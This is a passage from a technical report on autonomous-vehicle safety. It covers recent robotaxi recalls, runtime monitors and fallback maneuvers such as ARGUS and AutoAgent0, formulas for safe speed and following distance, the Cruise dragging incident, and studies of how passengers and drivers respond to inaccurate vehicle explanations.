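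Zoox itself gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a form that manufacturers fill in. Zoox left the cause blank, so the report doesn't establish whether the sensors failed to register the smoke or the software failed to treat it as a hazard. The vehicle braked late, so it did eventually respond to something. A smoke detector should have responded earlier, because smoke is a sign of danger even when it hides the vehicle behind it.

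Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, then released new software to the whole fleet on July 15. It said the update improved an existing ability to detect smoke, and that it had found no other event of this kind. The filing includes no test results for the new software. Failing to detect smoke can affect more than the vehicle itself. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US auto-safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

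### Water that the car did detect

Waymo's recall over flooded roads involved a different failure, because the car detected the hazard. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the vehicle into a San Antonio creek.

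The car failed to establish whether it could cross the water. Water hides the road surface, so a camera or lidar that locates a flood accurately may still provide little information about its depth. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filled in, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after detecting a flood on faster roads, which a better water detector alone would not have corrected.

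The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. In effect, these measures relied on outside forecasts instead of the car's own assessment of the road. They failed within a month, when another empty Waymo vehicle got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta on May 20. According to EVWire, the company said the water had risen faster than the National Weather Service issued alerts. Waymo stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April.

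In its May filing, Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy. Flooding disrupted the service again on November 18, when Waymo suspended it in the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one vehicle blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled on a flooded street. The report doesn't establish whether those cars stopped because they recognized the water, or drove in and couldn't continue.

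## What the vehicle should do when a check fails

When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, the car has to respond before anyone can confirm that the alarm is real. It has seven main options, listed from least to most disruptive.

| Response | What the car does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Saves the text, trajectory and sensor data for review | Storage and staff time |
| Replan | Discards the plan and generates another | A short delay |
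| Restrict maneuvers | Keeps its lane and doesn't overtake | A slower trip and missed turns |
| Slow down | Lowers its top speed | Delay, and faster traffic behind |
| Hand over | Lets an independent planner drive | Cruder driving and a delicate switch |
| Pull over | Leaves the traffic lane and stops | More driving while something is wrong |
| Stop in lane | Brakes to a standstill where it is | Blocked traffic and rear-end crashes |

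The order can change with the situation. Driving at 20 mph on a freeway may be more dangerous than stopping on its shoulder, and after a collision any movement of the car may endanger someone.

### Should a failed explanation stop the car?

Suppose a car's text describes a lane change but its trajectory goes straight. The mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, so a cautious engineer might conclude that the car should stop. The benchmark by Yu and colleagues gives this argument some support, because unsafe plans were more common among its mismatches. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories they collected from hazardous scenes, 10 contradicted their texts.

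The argument depends on what a needless stop costs. Stopping for an alarm reduces harm overall only if

*p × H > (1 − p) × C*

where *p* is the chance that the plan is really unsafe, *H* is the harm that stopping prevents and *C* is the harm that a needless stop causes. In the benchmark, the best monitor flagged 7 unsafe plans and 18 safe ones. Stopping would be worthwhile there if *H* were more than 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6, times *C*. But if only 1 alarm in 2,500 were real, as in the earlier illustration for ordinary roads, *H* would have to be about 2,500 times *C*. Many unsafe plans would also do no harm, because the car replaces them a tenth of a second later, and this lowers *H*.

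Needless stops can cause harm. If two cars travel at 15 meters per second and brake equally hard, a rear driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of at least 22.5 meters to avoid a collision, and many drivers leave less. A stopped car may also block an ambulance or be hidden from approaching drivers by a bend.

A failed text check may also be weak evidence about the trajectory. In tests by Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 drove almost the same without its text. In their left-right comparison, a rule that stopped the car for every contradiction would have stopped it in 54 percent of cases, although bends in the road may explain many of the contradictions.

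Mismatches can still be linked to danger when the text and the trajectory are weakly coupled, because a confusing scene could cause errors in each separately. A mismatch would then be a sign of a difficult scene, which would justify extra caution, such as checking the trajectory more closely and slowing down, but not an emergency stop. An explanation failure should stop the car only when separate evidence shows that the planned path is dangerous or that the car can no longer observe the road.

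### What each failure calls for

The following responses draw on that reasoning and the experiments described so far, but no one has tested the whole scheme on the road.

| Failure | First response | If it persists or other evidence confirms danger |
|---|---|---|
| Text missing or late | Log it and keep driving | Check whether trajectories are late too |
| Text ungrounded | Ignore the text and check the scene with another sensor | Restrict maneuvers and slow down |
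| Text contradicts the trajectory | Replan and check the new path for hazards | Restrict maneuvers, then hand over |
| Correct text about a wrong action | Confirm the hazard and brake, or hand over | Pull over |
| Sensing lost | Slow down to suit the remaining view | Hand over, pull over, or stop in lane |

A missing text matters mostly because it may indicate another problem, such as an overloaded computer. An overloaded computer may soon deliver trajectories late as well, which is a driving failure. The car should therefore monitor the timing of the text and the trajectories separately.

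An ungrounded text is more dangerous when it says the road is clear than when it describes a nonexistent obstacle. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians after the testers repeatedly told it the way was clear. The car could discard a text that another sensor contradicts and decode the trajectory again without it. Discarding the text would probably have little effect on Alpamayo 1.5 in ordinary scenes, but AutoVLA depends more on having some text, so developers would have to test this response on each model.

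When the text and the trajectory disagree, the text may be the part that is wrong, as it usually was in MindDrive, so the car shouldn't simply change the trajectory to match. Generating a second plan takes little computation, and independent software can check whether that plan passes too close to anyone. If mismatches continue, the car can avoid lane changes and overtaking, the maneuvers for which Alpamayo's texts were least reliable.

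An explanation rarely reveals the danger by itself, but it can when the text is correct and the planned action is wrong. If the explanation describes a red light and the trajectory crosses the stop line, the car should check the light with a separate detector and brake. If the car has already entered the intersection, clearing it may be safer than stopping in the path of cross traffic.

The car needs to respond fastest when it loses sensing, because every later decision depends on what it can observe. If one camera fails, the car may still be able to use the others to drive slowly to a parking place, but if it loses its entire view ahead, it can't safely look for a place to park.

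### Matching speed to sight

A car with a limited view should be able to stop within the distance it can reliably observe. If *d* is that distance, *t* is the delay before braking begins and *a* is the deceleration, the highest safe speed *v* satisfies

*v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = d*

The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. With 40 meters of reliable sight, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 meters per second squared, the equation becomes

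*0.5v + v² ÷ 8 = 40*

so *v* is 16 meters per second, or about 36 mph. The car covers 8 meters before it brakes and 32 meters while braking. The cap changes quickly with the conditions:

| Reliable sight | Delay | Braking | Speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 16.0 m/s (36 mph) |
| 20 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10.8 m/s (24 mph) |
| 40 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 11.7 m/s (26 mph) |
| 40 m | 4 s | 4 m/s² | 8.0 m/s (18 mph) |

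The third row might represent a slippery road. In the last row, the car waits four seconds for a decision before braking, which halves the cap.

"Reliable sight" must be the distance at which the car can detect the hardest object it must stop for, such as a person in dark clothing. A detector that detects trucks at 100 meters may detect that person at only 40. The formula assumes the obstacle is standing still. If another car is approaching on a narrow road, the two cars' combined stopping distances must fit within the visible distance, so both must drive more slowly.

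Slowing to the cap takes time too. Suppose a car is traveling at 25 meters per second when fog reduces its view to 40 meters. Braking to 16 meters per second takes 2.25 seconds and about 46 meters, farther than the car can see at the start. The car should therefore start slowing as visibility falls, before it reaches the limit.

### Keeping a safe stop ready

A car that looks for a safe stop only after a failure may not find one. Atakishiyev and colleagues mention planning fail-safe motion with formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets stated conditions. *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes such a method, in which the car plans its fail-safe motion before it needs it.

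Each time the planner proposes a trajectory, the software keeps only the first short segment and adds a path from there to a safe stop. It then checks the combined path against all the positions other road users could reach by legal driving or walking. If the path passes, the car drives the segment and stores the stopping path. If it fails, the car rejects the new plan and follows the stopping path it stored one step earlier.

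This gives the method a simple proof. If the car starts with a verified stop and only drives segments that have another verified stop at their end, it always has one available. This holds however complicated or unreliable the driving model is, because the car never carries out a proposal that lacks a verified stop.

The proof holds only if the brakes deliver the planned deceleration and the software has detected every relevant object or allows for hidden ones. A stop from 16 meters per second at 4 meters per second squared takes four seconds. If all the sensors fail at the start, the car must rely on old observations until it stops, so the check must already have covered everywhere that people and vehicles could legally go in that time. Someone could still step into the car's path illegally.

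Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal rules about safe distances and who must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For one car following another, the minimum gap is

*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − w² ÷ (2B)*

where *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time, *ρ*, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car may brake as hard as *B*. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

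The simulator tests in *AutoAgent0* (2026) used a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. If both cars travel at 15 meters per second, the gap is

*15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1 = 38 meters*

Assuming that the front car brakes no harder than the rear one would shrink the gap to 24 meters. The rule is exact, but how well it protects depends on numbers that people have to choose. More cautious numbers make merging harder and leave gaps that other drivers will fill.

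RSS is designed to ensure that a car doesn't cause a crash, which is a narrower goal than avoiding every crash. It also needs correct distances and speeds, so its formula can't be applied to a vehicle ahead that the car fails to detect.

In *AutoAgent0*, adding RSS to a driving model called SparseDriveV2 reduced the share of routes completed without collisions, traffic violations or timeouts from 63.8 to 55.6 percent. This is weak evidence against RSS itself, because its braking request took effect only if it scored higher than the original plan. A safety envelope can't protect anyone when the planner overrides it. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the RSS module requested braking, but the original plan to drive on scored higher, and the car hit the animals.

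A fallback should also be independent of whatever failed. If a VLA misreads the road, a second planner that uses the VLA's list of objects will repeat the mistake. When the cameras are blinded, a second network connected to the same cameras won't help, though lidar or radar might. If both planners share a computer or power supply, a single failure there can disable both. The car therefore has to choose its fallback based on what failed, and some faults may leave it with only the stored stopping maneuver.

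### Argus

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors an end-to-end driving model and takes over when the model's trajectory looks dangerous. The system has a hazard monitor and a gate that switches control between the model and a rule-based emergency driver.

The monitor predicts the motion of the car and everyone around it for the next three seconds. To allow for errors, it gradually enlarges the outlines of vehicles, up to 130 percent for its own car and 200 percent for others. It records a hazard if the outlines will overlap and the predicted time of collision isn't getting later. It also checks for missed stop signs, red lights and stalls, which it defines as near-standstills away from any stop signal. The gate acts only when enough of the latest checks, not just one, find a problem, and it returns control only after a run of safe checks.

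During a takeover, the rule-based driver searches a grid map for a path around fixed obstacles. It then treats each relevant vehicle, pedestrian, obstacle or stop line as something to follow at a safe distance, calculates a speed for each and chooses the lowest.

The tests covered three driving models on 220 short routes and 20 long ones in the CARLA simulator. The short routes gave these results:

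| Driving model | Successful routes, without and with Argus | Collisions per km, without and with Argus | Stalls per km, without and with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% → 32.7% | 8.23 → 4.31 | 3.51 → 0.64 |
| UniAD | 14.1% → 39.6% | 10.66 → 4.90 | 2.30 → 0.61 |
| VAD | 17.3% → 39.1% | 10.67 → 5.16 | 3.11 → 0.92 |

Across all the routes, Argus prevented 64.38 percent of violations. Driving scores, which combine progress with penalties for violations, rose by an average of 150.30 percent. That average combines gains of 54 percent on the short routes and 247 percent on the long ones. On the long routes, every model started below 1 point out of 100, and none completed a route successfully, even with Argus. The short-route results are a better guide. They show a large improvement, but the cars still crashed four or five times per kilometer.

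Argus intervened before 94.2 percent of the violations, and 63.9 percent of its takeovers were necessary. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation, so more than a third were false alarms. That rate is tolerable when the response is a short period of rule-based driving, but it would be much less so if every takeover stopped the car.

The paper proves that Argus keeps the car safe or restores safety in the next frame if perception and the model of vehicle motion are accurate. When the team gave Argus perfect information about other vehicles and stop signals from the simulator, stop-signal violations disappeared, but the cars still had about four collisions per kilometer on the short routes. The proof evidently omits something that matters in simulation. Accurate perception doesn't reveal what another driver will do next, and a gate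 that waits for several warnings may act too late.

The emergency driver's braking is set to 20 meters per second squared, roughly twice what ordinary tires can deliver on dry pavement. A driver tuned to this setting may brake too late in a real car, so developers would have to retune it and repeat the tests.

Argus is independent of the driving model but relies on the same sensors. A separate network builds the monitor's view of the scene from the car's cameras, so mud or glare could mislead both networks. Building that view takes most of the monitor's average 365 milliseconds per frame. Wang and colleagues place sensor faults and control delays outside the system's scope, so Argus is better suited to handling a bad plan when the scene is visible than to handling a loss of view.

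### AutoAgent0 and the plan that nothing approves

*AutoAgent0* checks trajectories before the car follows them, using a perception system separate from the driving model. In the main tests, SparseDriveV2 drove with six cameras, while the checker used another detector with lidar, radar and its own front camera. If the driving cameras malfunctioned, the checker would still have data from its own sensors.

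The checker gives each proposed trajectory a score:

*score = N × A × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) ÷ 12*

*N* is 0 if the checker predicts an imminent collision and 1 otherwise. *A* is 1 if the trajectory ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on a shoulder and 0 off the road or on a sidewalk. *P* is 0 if the time to collision with a pedestrian is too short. The remaining terms reward time to collision (*T*), progress (*E*) and lane keeping (*L*). A trajectory needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass.

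Any one of the first three terms can make the whole score zero, which rejects the plan. High scores on some of the other terms can make up for low scores on others, so a plan with a poor time to collision with another vehicle can still score 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, and pass. The SparseDriveV2 version also checks the lane and road surface only at the trajectory's endpoint. Approval under these rules therefore doesn't prove that a plan is safe.

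If all the driving model's proposals fail, a vision-language model chooses from fifteen recovery maneuvers, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing, or passing an obstacle on the left. Software generates versions of the chosen maneuver with different speeds and distances, and the checker scores them. After a rejection, the vision-language model receives the reason and tries again. The main tests allowed up to three calls to it.

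If no recovery maneuver passes either, the car brakes. According to the paper, this braking doesn't need to pass the checker and carries no similar assurance. It might be the best remaining choice, but the car may already be too close to stop, or braking may leave it in the path of another vehicle. A stored stopping path like the one Pek and colleagues describe would provide the missing assurance, because the car would have checked the stop before accepting the plan that led to this situation.

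Tests on 200 routes in Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of unusual situations, show what each part contributes:

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the checker, braking after rejection | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved object detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery maneuvers | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The checker cut collisions by almost four fifths, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because braking was often its best option. Better detection reduced collisions and increased route completion. Adding recovery maneuvers then let many more cars finish their routes but nearly tripled collisions, since moving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. A developer who looked only at completed routes would miss this increase in collisions.

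Making the checker stricter had a similar effect. On a subset of 34 routes, raising the passing score from 0.43 to 0.60 reduced collisions from 2 to 1 but increased timeouts from 2 to 8. At 0.84, there were no collisions and 12 timeouts. These counts are small, and simulated timeouts are a poor measure of the risk that a stationary car creates for other people. They still show that a stricter checker can reduce both collisions and progress, and that rejecting every imperfect plan leaves many cars stuck.

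The recovery maneuvers depend on a language model that can also misread the scene. In one test with a blocking vehicle, Qwen3.5-9B misjudged the vehicle's motion and which side to pass on, then collided and timed out. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the motion, but it began by braking and waiting, which gave it time to recognize the blockage from later images and pass safely.

The simulation paused whenever the recovery system called the language model and resumed when the answer arrived, but a car on a road would keep moving. In a separate timing test, the default model, Claude Opus 5, took a median of 4.69 seconds to respond. A car moving at 16 meters per second would travel 75 meters in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results don't show that the system protects the car during such a delay, and that a real vehicle would need separate low-level safety control. Faster software would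 then be responsible for stopping the car, and the language model could help it get moving again.

### When pulling over was the wrong response

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her still underneath. It traveled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before stopping again, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) suspension order. She survived with serious injuries.

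Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to their reports, which Cruise published in January 2024, the car struck the woman with its front but classified the crash as a side impact and lost track of where she was. Cruise's software chose what to do after a crash partly based on this classification, and after a side impact it tried to move the car out of the lane. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

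Pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane, and Cruise had designed the maneuver as a safety response. It failed because the software chose it based on the same mistaken perception that had made a response necessary. A consistency check would have found nothing wrong, since the system was meant to pull over after a side impact. After any collision with a person, the car should stay still until independent evidence shows that nobody is underneath it or in its path. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary after a crash like this one.

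Cruise also failed to report the dragging properly. The day after the crash, its staff met city officials, the DMV and NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew of it. The DMV said the video it first saw ended at the initial stop. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that staff had meant to deceive them.

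The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing safety and misrepresentation. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Department of Justice, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors, its majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

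## What to tell people when the explanation is unreliable

While a car slows down or replans after an alarm, its screen and speaker may still be presenting the text that caused it. The explanation channel (the software, screen and speaker that give people reasons for the car's actions) therefore needs its own fallback. Developers can choose from four main designs.

Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger slows from 30 to 15 mph in fog. Its VLA generates the text "Slow down for the stopped van ahead." Lidar detects no van, and an image-quality test shows that fog has reduced the cameras' range.

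| Design | What the passenger reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show the text anyway | "Slowing for a stopped van ahead" | The passenger may believe in a van that isn't there |
| Add a confidence mark | "Slowing for a stopped van ahead (low confidence)" | The passenger may doubt the braking instead of the sentence |
| Use a fixed message | "Slowing to 15 mph. Poor visibility." | It leaves out details that could expose an error |
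| Admit ignorance | "Slowing down. Reason unknown." | It may cause alarm and gives the passenger nothing to do |

The fixed message is accurate only if the values in it are. The imagined dashboard message about an 85 mph limit also had fixed wording, but its number came from a misread sign. Every value should therefore come from a measurement or check outside the VLA, such as the car's actual speed or the state of its brakes.

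A message can mislead even when every fact in it is true. The passenger in the fog will probably infer that the car slowed down because of poor visibility. That inference is correct if a conventional speed rule lowered the speed. If the VLA chose the lower speed, nobody has established the cause, and the message should give only the speed.

### How people react to wrong explanations

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States videos of simulated drives, each 10 to 30 seconds long. Each participant watched nine randomly chosen scenes three times, with the same lawful driving but a different explanation each time. In one scene, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second explanation changed the pedestrian to a cyclist, which made the reason false. The third also gave a false action, merging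 right.

| Response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Many participants must have noticed the errors, because a wrong reason halved satisfaction. The pedestrian was visible and each scene came with three different explanations, which made the errors easy to notice. The results are a less certain guide to behavior in a real car, because the participants only stated a preference and their average age was under 24.

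People's confidence in the driving fell when the explanations were wrong, although the driving never changed. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanations and the driving, to reassure riders when only the explanation is wrong, but warn that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected. They are connected in a VLA, so if the explanation calls a pedestrian a cyclist, the planner may have misread the pedestrian too, and some loss of confidence is reasonable.

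The researchers also advise developers to get the action right before the reason, based partly on participants' comments. In the ratings, a false reason lowered comfort by 1.11 points, and adding a false action lowered it by another 0.77. The first drop was also larger on the other three measures. But no participant saw a false action with a true reason, so the experiment can't separate the two effects or confirm the advice.

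Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, came closer to measuring behavior. They gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, the spoken explanations were deliberately vague, using "vehicle" for everything from a bicycle to a van. On the other two, the explanations were specific, but the researchers made one of 22 wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. These errors never affected the driving. Participants pressed a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe, but the button did not control the car.

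| Average response | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors made people more anxious and more likely to press the button. Still, participants pressed it an average of 4.9 times for 12 wrong explanations, so they reacted to fewer than half of them, and some presses probably had other causes. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking the car's decisions.

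The vague explanations did about as well as the specific ones that were nearly always right. The paper's abstract links vague explanations to lower feelings of safety, but the difference was a statistically insignificant 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. This is the best available evidence for fixed messages, although the vague explanations still gave reasons. The researchers could also guarantee that the explanations were true. Their software checked its learned model's predictions against the simulator's record of the scene, which a car on a real road doesn't have, and switched to fixed rules when a prediction was wrong.

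People can notice an error in an explanation only if they have something to compare it with. A passenger can look through the windshield for a pedestrian the explanation mentions, but can't check what the planner predicted another driver would do. *What Did My Car Say?* cites earlier work in which non-experts tended to accept wrong explanations from an AI system. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that participants could not detect hallucinated details in explanations of an agent's behavior, but the evidence is weak. The odds that participants perceived a hallucination were 1.62 times as high when one was present, and the standard error implies a range from about 0.3 to 10, which is consistent with anything from no detection to good detection.

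### Choosing the fallback message

Showing the generated text anyway is a poor default because its reliability varies so much from scene to scene that a passenger could hardly learn when to believe it. In the simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5's text contained hallucinations 17 to 19 percent of the time when a pedestrian stood in the lane, but almost never when a stopped car blocked it. When the stopped car left the lane clear, the rate rose from 1.4 percent when the car was far away to 21.7 percent when it was near.

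A consistency monitor misses a false sentence that matches the car's motion, so waiting for an alarm before hiding the text wouldn't solve this. A developer who still wants to show generated text should at least set the alarm to go off at the slightest sign of a mismatch, since a false alarm would only replace a sentence rather than stop the car.

Some evidence supports putting confidence marks beside explanations. Omeiza and colleagues cite an experiment in which a heartbeat animation helped people match their trust to the automation's uncertainty, and another in which a display at the edge of the driver's view reduced workload and improved takeovers. Those displays showed the vehicle's uncertainty, but a mark beside a sentence would have to show how likely the sentence is to be true. The VLA's own confidence is a bad guide to that, as the tests of Alpamayo-R1 with damaged images showed.

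None of these experiments tested a message admitting that the reason is unknown. Kaufman and colleagues advise developers to deploy explanations only if they are confident the explanations are accurate, or potentially not at all, but their study had no group without explanations. Passenger ratings may also be the wrong way to judge such a message. *A Transparency Paradox?* cites research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones, so an empty but reassuring sentence might score better than an honest one.

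The safest default is therefore to give passengers a fixed message and include a reason only when separate evidence supports it. Passengers will want to know why the car stopped hard, so if the cause is unconfirmed, the message should state that the reason is unknown and what the car will do next. The car should record the generated text in its log. This is a judgment from indirect evidence, since no experiment compared all four designs.

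Developers also have to decide what the car should do after it gives someone a false explanation. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) warns that a successful conversation after a driving failure could lead people to accept the car again before its driving improves. It recommends judging such attempts to repair trust by what people later trust each part of the system to do, as well as by their immediate reactions.

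### Could a passenger stop the speeding car?

Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation can protect people by exposing an error. In the example of the altered 35 mph sign, a passenger who reads "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could press an emergency stop button. They did not test this, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the passenger's time to react.

Suppose the car starts at 35 mph, or 15.6 meters per second, and accelerates at 2 meters per second squared as the message begins. After *t* seconds, its speed is 15.6 + 2*t*. If the button makes it brake at 4 meters per second squared, the results are:

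| Time until the passenger presses | Speed | Distance already covered | Further distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 48 mph | 56 m | 59 m |
| 6 s | 62 mph | 130 m | 96 m |
| 10 s | 80 mph | 256 m | 159 m |

An attentive passenger would probably need about six seconds to respond. Hearing the sentence takes about three seconds, and drivers need another 2.72 seconds on average to take over when a car asks them to, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). With that delay, the car would travel about 226 meters before stopping, compared with 31 meters if it had braked immediately from 35 mph. The passenger could end the speeding sooner, but not in time to protect someone at a crosswalk 100 meters ahead.

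The passenger also has to be listening and recognize the error. The sticker was hard to see, but most people would realize that 85 mph is wrong for an ordinary street. If the car had read 45 instead, few would object. A passenger would also feel the acceleration, so the sentence may add little. In the simulator, participants had nothing else to do and had been told to press a button, yet they reacted to fewer than half of the wrong explanations.

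False explanations can also cause needless interventions. In Kaufman's experiment, when the car drove correctly but the stated reason was wrong, people preferred to take control in about three quarters of cases. If passengers acted on that preference with a stop button, they would stop cars that were driving properly.

The claim is therefore plausible for a gross error and an alert passenger, but a developer shouldn't count on it as a safeguard. Announcing a large increase in speed several seconds before starting it would help more, because the passenger could object while the car was still at 35 mph. The message could be "Speeding up to 85 mph," which gives the warning without repeating the false speed limit. The car could also check the sign against a map, which wouldn't depend on the passenger.

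### Drivers who have to take over

When a car asks its driver to take over, a poor message can directly cause a crash. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) distinguish this situation from full automation, where explanations mainly support passengers' trust and comfort.

*Takeover requests for automated driving* (Huang and Pitts, 2021) compared giving drivers 4 and 7 seconds of warning. Twenty-four students aged 20 to 29 played a spot-the-difference game while a simulated car drove itself at 60 mph. When construction blocked the lane, the car signaled with a yellow circle, a beep, a vibrating belt or a combination of these. The driver then had to move into the adjacent lane with more room.

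| Average result | 4-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate steering or accelerator input | 1.749 s | 1.789 s |
| Car more than 6 feet from the lane's center | 2.90 s | 2.91 s |
| Maximum acceleration | 11.23 m/s² | 10.67 m/s² |

Atakishiyev and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that a shorter warning produces a faster but poorer takeover. The effects are in that direction but small. With the shorter warning, drivers responded 0.04 seconds sooner, and their maximum acceleration was about 5 percent higher. The time they took to start changing lanes did not differ significantly. The margin that remained differed more, at about 1.1 seconds with the short warning and 4.1 seconds with the long one.

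These drivers had practiced and received a request about every two minutes, so they were unusually well prepared. Across the studies in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Very short warnings can also be stressful. *Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-automated Vehicles* describes another simulator experiment with 24 people, who reacted fastest with a 3-second warning but reported a high workload.

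The car should first signal "take over" and give the reason only if time remains, because a three-second spoken reason would use up most of a four-second warning. Vibration is a good choice for that signal. In an experiment by Huang and Pitts, which used one-second signals with no explanation, drivers responded in 1.63 to 1.71 seconds when the signal included vibration and in 1.81 to 2.00 seconds when it didn't.

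Directions need particular care because a signal on the left can mean either "move left" or "danger on the left." Of the participants, 92 percent preferred a signal on the side they should move toward. A false direction could send the driver into another vehicle, so the car should give a direction only after a separate check that the lane is free.

If visibility falls gradually, the car can prepare the driver much earlier. *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (2022) describes an experiment in which an audio warning 20 seconds before the takeover request made drivers put aside their other tasks sooner and watch the road more closely. A fixed message such as "Visibility is getting worse. Prepare to drive" would be enough, and an image-quality test could trigger it without the car generating any text.

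Drivers who can't understand a system may intervene too late or too early. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes 103 interviews with Tesla users, which linked delayed intervention to system decisions that drivers couldn't understand. It also describes interviews with 26 safety drivers who took over early to compensate for faulty software. A false explanation could plausibly encourage drivers to wait by justifying a dangerous maneuver, or to take over early by casting doubt on a safe one.

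### Remote staff and emergency responders

A remote assistant can compare the generated text with camera and sensor data, so hiding the text could remove a useful clue. Omeiza and colleagues argue that exposing perception errors can help operators recognize when to intervene and help developers correct the system, even if passengers gain nothing from it. In the fog, the most useful message for the assistant is a description of the conflict: "Generated text describes a van; lidar detects none." The assistant should see the camera images first, because a fluent sentence could influence what they look for. The message must also be short, since one person may be helping several cars.

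Investigators need more than this, including the original text and the data to check it. Omeiza (2022) notes in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* that explanations can help investigators only if they are comprehensive and somebody can guarantee that they are correct and faithful.

A firefighter who approaches a stopped robotaxi needs to know whether it will move, how to keep it still, whether anyone is inside, and how to reach the operator, but can usually wait to learn why it stopped. None of the experiments above tested messages for responders, but responders are in a similar position to pedestrians, who can't access the information inside the car. According to *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), pedestrians depend on external displays and the car's movement, and they understand the movement best when it agrees with the display.

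A car that displays "Stopped" and then creeps forward is worse than one with no display. As the Cruise crash showed, a stationary robotaxi can start moving again while someone is underneath it. The display should show "This car will not move" only when separate software has confirmed that the brakes are holding and the motor can't drive the wheels. Otherwise it should warn people to keep clear.

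## Preventing repeated switching between driving modes

A safety response can cause harm if the car keeps starting and ending it. Suppose a robotaxi is driving toward a low sun at 15 meters per second, about 34 mph. Once a second, its software scores the camera view from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). If the score is below 0.50, the car enters a degraded mode and brakes at 3 meters per second squared toward a cap of 7 meters per second. If the score is 0.50 or higher, the car returns to normal driving and accelerates at 2 meters per second squared back to 15 meters per second.

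| Time | Score | Mode | Speed | Next second |
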